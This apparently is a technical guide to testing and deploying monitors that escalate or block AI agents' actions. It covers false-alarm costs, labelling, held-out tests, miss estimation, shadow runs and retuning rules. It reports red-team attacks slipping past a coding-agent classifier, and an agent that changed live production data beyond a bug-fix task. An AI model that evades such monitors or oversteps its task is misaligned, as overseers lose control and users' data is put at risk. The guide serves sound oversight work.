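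Asking the user helps only if the user considers the question. The earlier cost example assumed that asking would leave 20% of the harm, which made it the best response when the probability of harm was between 1.25% and 40%. The paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If asking left 86% of the harm and the other costs stayed the same, it would be best only when the probability of harm was between about 7.4% and 9.3%. At the 95% approval rate seen after 50 prompts, asking would never be best. If frequent questions cause even part of that inattention, false alarms can make asking ineffective, even though asking was meant to limit the disruption they cause.

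Small losses can also accumulate within a task. Suppose each unnecessary restriction removes 2% of the task's remaining value, perhaps because the agent has to use a slower tool or leave out a useful step. Over 200 actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% would cause an average of 0.8 unnecessary restrictions and lose about 1.6% of the task's value, while a rate of 8.5% would cause an average of 17 and lose about 29%. An override that wrongly ended one task in 20 would lose only 5% on average.

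False alarms do the most harm when they trigger long-lasting restrictions. Suppose each action in a 200-action task has an independent 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm. If a false alarm removes a tool for the rest of the task, the agent lacks that tool for about 31% of its actions on average. If the tool comes back after 20 actions, the average falls to about 7%.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the user needs. Suppose one stops a medical assistant from suggesting doses for the rest of a conversation. This doesn't affect someone asking about side effects, but a patient who needs help adjusting a dose can't get the advice they came for. An overseer who treats the restriction as mild in both cases will underestimate the harm, and should measure how often users leave without the help they asked for.

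## Testing a trigger before and during deployment

To find out how often a trigger restricts people needlessly or lets harm through, an overseer has to compare the trigger's decisions with independent judgments of the same cases. This should begin before the trigger can affect anyone. The usual order is to write down which cases need escalation, have several people label examples, set some of those examples aside for testing, run the trigger on real work without letting it intervene, and then release it in stages.

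### Defining and labelling the cases

In the running example, the 50 important actions were those that a careful reviewer would want to check. Two reviewers could apply that definition differently, so a usable one has to name kinds of action and give examples that do and don't need a check. For the branch deletion, it might say that deleting the user's own copies needs no check, but deleting anything on the shared server requires asking the user first unless they named the branch. It should also specify when to escalate. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a monitor that steps in when the agent first introduces a risky change may block harmless work, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to stop it.

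*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, is a good example of how to do the labelling. Two experts judged each output without seeing which model had produced it, any automated score or the other expert's verdict. They could flag a case as ambiguous, and a third expert settled disputes only after the researchers had measured how well the first two agreed. The researchers also analysed 40 borderline cases separately.

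The share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement when most cases are ordinary. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three people mark the points at which someone should have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action got a mark from all three. Compared two at a time, their verdicts matched 73% of the time, but random marks at the same overall rate would have matched about 71% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

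α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.2738/0.2874 ≈ 0.05.

An alpha above 0.80 usually counts as strong agreement, and one from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of automatic emergency braking. Modgil's result comes from a single run, so other runs might give a very different figure. The instructions were also hard to get right. One person at first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

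When agreement is low, the overseer should first check whether the labellers had enough information. The raters in the braking study saw only an overhead reconstruction of the traffic, and the researchers suggest that video from the driver's position could have improved agreement. If the definition is vague, the overseer can add a rule and have people label the cases again. If they still disagree when the facts and rules are clear, the case is probably borderline, and the label should record the split.

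Benchmark designers often remove such cases instead. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents recognise and respond to risk, reports an alpha of 0.742 after dropping samples that were ambiguous or had several defensible labels. Dropping them is reasonable for a benchmark that needs one right answer per case, but an overseer who does the same won't learn how a trigger handles borderline states.

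### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect trigger will appear wrong 10% of the time. A trigger that is right 90% of the time will appear right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if its errors are independent of the labellers'.

Labeling errors distort a trigger's measured performance much more when few cases need escalation. Suppose a reviewer labels the 10,000 actions in the running example and correctly identifies all 50 that need escalation, but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,950. About 150 actions are now labeled positive, and about 100 of those labels are wrong. A perfect trigger would appear to miss two-thirds of the cases that need escalation. A second person should therefore check every positive label, which here means only about 150 actions.

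In Pochampally's study, each student agreed with the other two on 73.8% to 79.8% of the scenarios. The best model agreed with the students' majority label on 73.4%, so a higher score might have shown little more than a closer match to three people's habits. High agreement can also come from a bad method. After looking at the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that chose a response by searching for words that suggested risk or missing information. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs that differed in one important feature.

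Matched pairs are therefore worth including in the labelled set. Liu and colleagues point out that if a trigger has to get both halves of a pair right, acting at random scores at most 25% on average.

### Keeping a test set apart

The overseer needs separate cases for choosing a threshold and for testing it, because the candidate that scores best usually does so partly by luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, compared three ways of running an agent on 40 tasks, with two runs per task. The best one beat the baseline by 3.75 percentage points, a net gain of three successes in 80 runs, but its gain on 40 new tasks was zero.

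Xu and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. An overseer should also keep actions from the same session or incident together. Otherwise, the test set contains near copies of cases used for tuning. Testing on actions from the most recent weeks also gives a more accurate estimate of how the trigger will perform next month. Once the overseer changes the trigger in response to the test results, those cases become tuning cases, and the next version needs new test cases.

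### How many cases are enough

Anthropic found that auto mode missed about nine of 52 cases, or 17%. That result would be unsurprising if the true miss rate were anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Halving the width of this interval takes about four times as many cases. With that many cases and the same share of misses, it would still run from about 13% to 23%.

Finding no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases and a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%, so a test with no misses rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. At the running example's base rate, 300 cases that need escalation would take six weeks to occur, and reviewers would have to review 60,000 actions to find them all.

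Testing a monitor on several variants of one case provides less evidence than testing it on the same number of separate cases. Two monitors made no mistakes on the 160 test contexts of Jing and colleagues, who note that these come from only 40 scenarios. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.9% if all 160 contexts were independent, but up to 7.2% if a monitor always got the four versions of a scenario all right or all wrong.

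### Which figures to report

By accuracy, the trigger in the running example (97.9%) is worse than one that never fires (99.5%).

AUROC can mislead too, because it counts the whole ranking equally, but reviewers only ever see the top. Here are two invented monitors for the same 10,000 actions:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the 50 important actions rank | All just below the top 5% of harmless actions | 45 above every harmless action, 5 in the middle |
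| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Important actions among the first 100 alarms | 0 | 45 |

Reporting misses at a fixed alarm budget is more useful. In the labelled week from the cost example, the trigger misses 17 of the 50 harmful actions with a budget of 150 checks and 10 with a budget of 500. An overseer can compare these budgets with the reviewers' available hours.

Calibration matters most near the threshold. In the cost example, a check was worthwhile above a 0.67% chance of harm. Suppose a monitor assigned a 0.5% chance of harm to the 350 actions scoring from 0.4 to 0.6, but 2% of them were actually harmful. The overseer would leave them unchecked and let seven harmful actions through each week. Because these actions are only 3.5% of the total, the mistake would add 0.05 percentage points to the expected calibration error.

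A monitor can also rank cases well and still be wrong around a fixed threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 language models that rated the severity of problems in 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference rating was 8, but Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model at ranking sessions, rated it 5. Apollo describes seven models' ratings of this session, which ranged from 2 to 7. If an overseer had reviewed only sessions rated 7 or above, just three of those seven models would have rated this one high enough for review. The reference ratings came from other language models, so they are not an independent standard, although Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 they checked.

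Results should be reported separately for each type of action. Apollo found that most models rated undesirable deletions more reliably than failures to follow instructions, so a pooled figure depends on the mix of actions tested. Each result should include its sample size, because a trigger that catches all ten deletions in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 26%.

The report should also give the delay before escalation, and count a case as caught only if the overseer still had time to prevent the harm. For example, a trigger that fires in nine of ten bad runs has caught only five if four of those alarms come after the data is gone.

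### Running silently, then releasing in stages

In a silent run, or shadow mode, the trigger scores real actions and records what it would have done, but changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline and simulator tests and before a limited release. Reviewers can then compare the recorded alarms with incident reports, as *SECUREVENT* (2026) recommends for security monitoring. Real conditions expose problems that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested skill updates for physical agents, and its shadow runs found an average of 17 more cases per trial in which behaviour had drifted from policy.

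Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes testing a monitor on one production system. The monitor looks for reports in which a language model has turned an internal error into plausible text. In its first silent run, it wrongly flagged repeated star ratings, a mistake that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed this and ran the monitor silently for another 26 days without an alarm.

Wu had set the conditions for switching the monitor on before reading the results from its silent mode. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the monitor needed either a confirmed catch or a clean period, and it had to cost almost nothing on days without alarms. Changing one setting would return it to silent mode. While checking that setting, Wu found that it never reached the program, so the monitor would have stayed silent while appearing to be on. After this was fixed, the monitor's verdicts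 still had no effect for a day because the program added them too late to change any scores. An overseer should therefore run a known bad case through the entire system as soon as a trigger goes live.

The active monitor then raised no alarms in 12 observed days. Its precision was therefore 0/0, which Wu had committed in advance to calling undefined rather than 100%. The lack of alarms could mean either that there was nothing to detect or that the monitor couldn't detect it.

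A staged release can show how an agent retries after a refusal and whether users answer questions carefully, which a silent run can't, and it limits the damage if something goes wrong. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for enterprise customers at first so that their administrators could review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, non-interactive runs and a configuration for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval after the default reached every plan.

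Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex requests review, how often Auto-review approves or denies, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it and which commands it flags most. These figures measure friction but don't show when Auto-review has approved a harmful action. To find those cases, OpenAI relies on separate campaigns in which people and AI systems try to get bad actions past it.

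### Finding misses in use

An overseer can find misses by reviewing a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. In the labelled week, a threshold of 0.4 leaves 9,500 actions unflagged, 1,500 of them scoring from 0.2 to 0.4 and 8,000 scoring below 0.2. Suppose reviewers check one in ten of the higher group and one in 25 of the lower group every week for ten weeks, with these results:

| Score | Unflagged actions | Reviewed | Harmful actions found | Weight | Estimated misses |
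|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Below 0.2 | 80,000 | 3,200 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 95,000 | 4,700 | 8 | | 110 |

Each harmful action found in the sample represents ten or 25 in the full set, depending on its group, which gives an estimate of 110 misses. Without these weights, finding eight in 4,700 would suggest about 162 misses, which is too high because the reviewers deliberately oversampled the riskier group. If the trigger caught 400 harmful actions over the same ten weeks, the estimated miss rate is 110/510, or about 22%. The true rate in this invented example is 20%.

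The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight misses found in the audit. A standard interval for weighted counts runs from about 43 to 249 misses, or a miss rate of about 10% to 38%. At two minutes per action, the audit also takes nearly 16 hours a week, almost as long as checking the 500 alarms.

Planted cases give a tighter estimate for less work, because the overseer already knows the right answer. If an overseer plants 30 imitations of bad actions a week for ten weeks and the trigger catches 240 of the 300, its miss rate on them is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%. The imitations must be harmless even if they are approved. When Anthropic tested its 1,053 paid reviewers, it changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous.

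Planted cases only measure performance on problems someone thought to imitate. Wu's rules caught all six known cases they were built to catch and none of four new kinds. In 16 of 24 past incidents, there was no user-facing text for the monitor to read. Planted cases are still useful for checking that a detector works at all. For each known case, Wu switched off the detector meant to catch it and confirmed that the case then went undetected.

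Planting known problems among the unflagged actions also tests the reviewers, whose attention may fall over a long session. If they recognise only 80% of the planted problems, and real ones are about as hard to spot, the estimate of 110 misses should rise to about 138. Complaints and incident reports can add cases. Wu's rules count any failure within the monitor's scope as a miss if a person finds it first.

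### The retest of auto mode

Apollo Research's retest of auto mode shows how separate cases can test a repair. In a two-week pilot, Apollo placed synthetic attacks in real coding sessions, then shared a set of successful attacks and its recommendations with Anthropic. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including on a held-out set that Anthropic never saw.

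On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are roughly consistent, since halving a 12% miss rate and adding 2% of the other 88% gives about 7.8%.

The held-out result suggests that the changes also work on new attacks of the same general kind. The 7% is weaker evidence of this because it includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic could have fixed one by one without making the classifier better at recognising others. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attacks, which readers would need to calculate a confidence interval, or report whether the stricter classifier raised more false alarms.

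Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate isn't necessarily lower, though, because a miss rate depends on the mix of cases. For example, a monitor that misses 5% of obvious problems and 40% of subtle ones misses about 7% overall if 6% of the problems are subtle, and 22.5% if half of them are. Auto mode's misses on real overeager actions mostly involved misread consent, which a set of malicious attacks may hardly test.

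### Rules for retuning

An overseer who waits for bad results before deciding what counts as bad will be tempted to explain them away. The rules for retuning should therefore exist before release, along with a stricter default that applies until someone has finished the work. Apollo Research plans to repeat its tests when a developer releases a new monitor or when the risk from the agents rises. For the running example, with a threshold of 0.4 and about 500 alarms a week, the rules might be:

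| What happens | What the overseer does | Stricter default meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly alarms fall below 400 or rise above 600 | Labels 200 recent actions to find the cause | Checks actions scoring 0.2 or more in the types that changed |
| The agent, the monitor or its instructions change | Repeats the held-out and planted tests, then runs the new version silently | Keeps the old version, or requires approval for irreversible actions if that is impossible |
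| The agent gets a new tool | Collects and labels cases that use it | Requires approval for every use that changes something |
| Anyone finds a serious miss | Searches recent records for similar actions and adds the case to the known set | Requires approval for that type of action |
| The weekly audit finds four or more misses | Recalibrates on fresh labels and tests the new threshold | Checks actions scoring 0.2 or more |

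The limit of four allows for chance, since the audit in the example finds an average of 0.8 misses a week, and at that rate it would find four or more by chance in only about one week in 110. A single miss shouldn't change the threshold, because a trigger with a 20% miss rate is expected to let through ten harmful actions a week. But that miss may reveal a type of action that the trigger can't detect, and requiring approval for that type is safer than slightly changing the threshold for all actions.

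The overseer also needs enough reviewers for the stricter default. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 for all actions would raise the weekly checks from 500 to 2,000, and the review time from about 17 hours to 67. If the reviewers don't have that much time, the rule should reduce the number of actions the agents may take until the new threshold passes its test.
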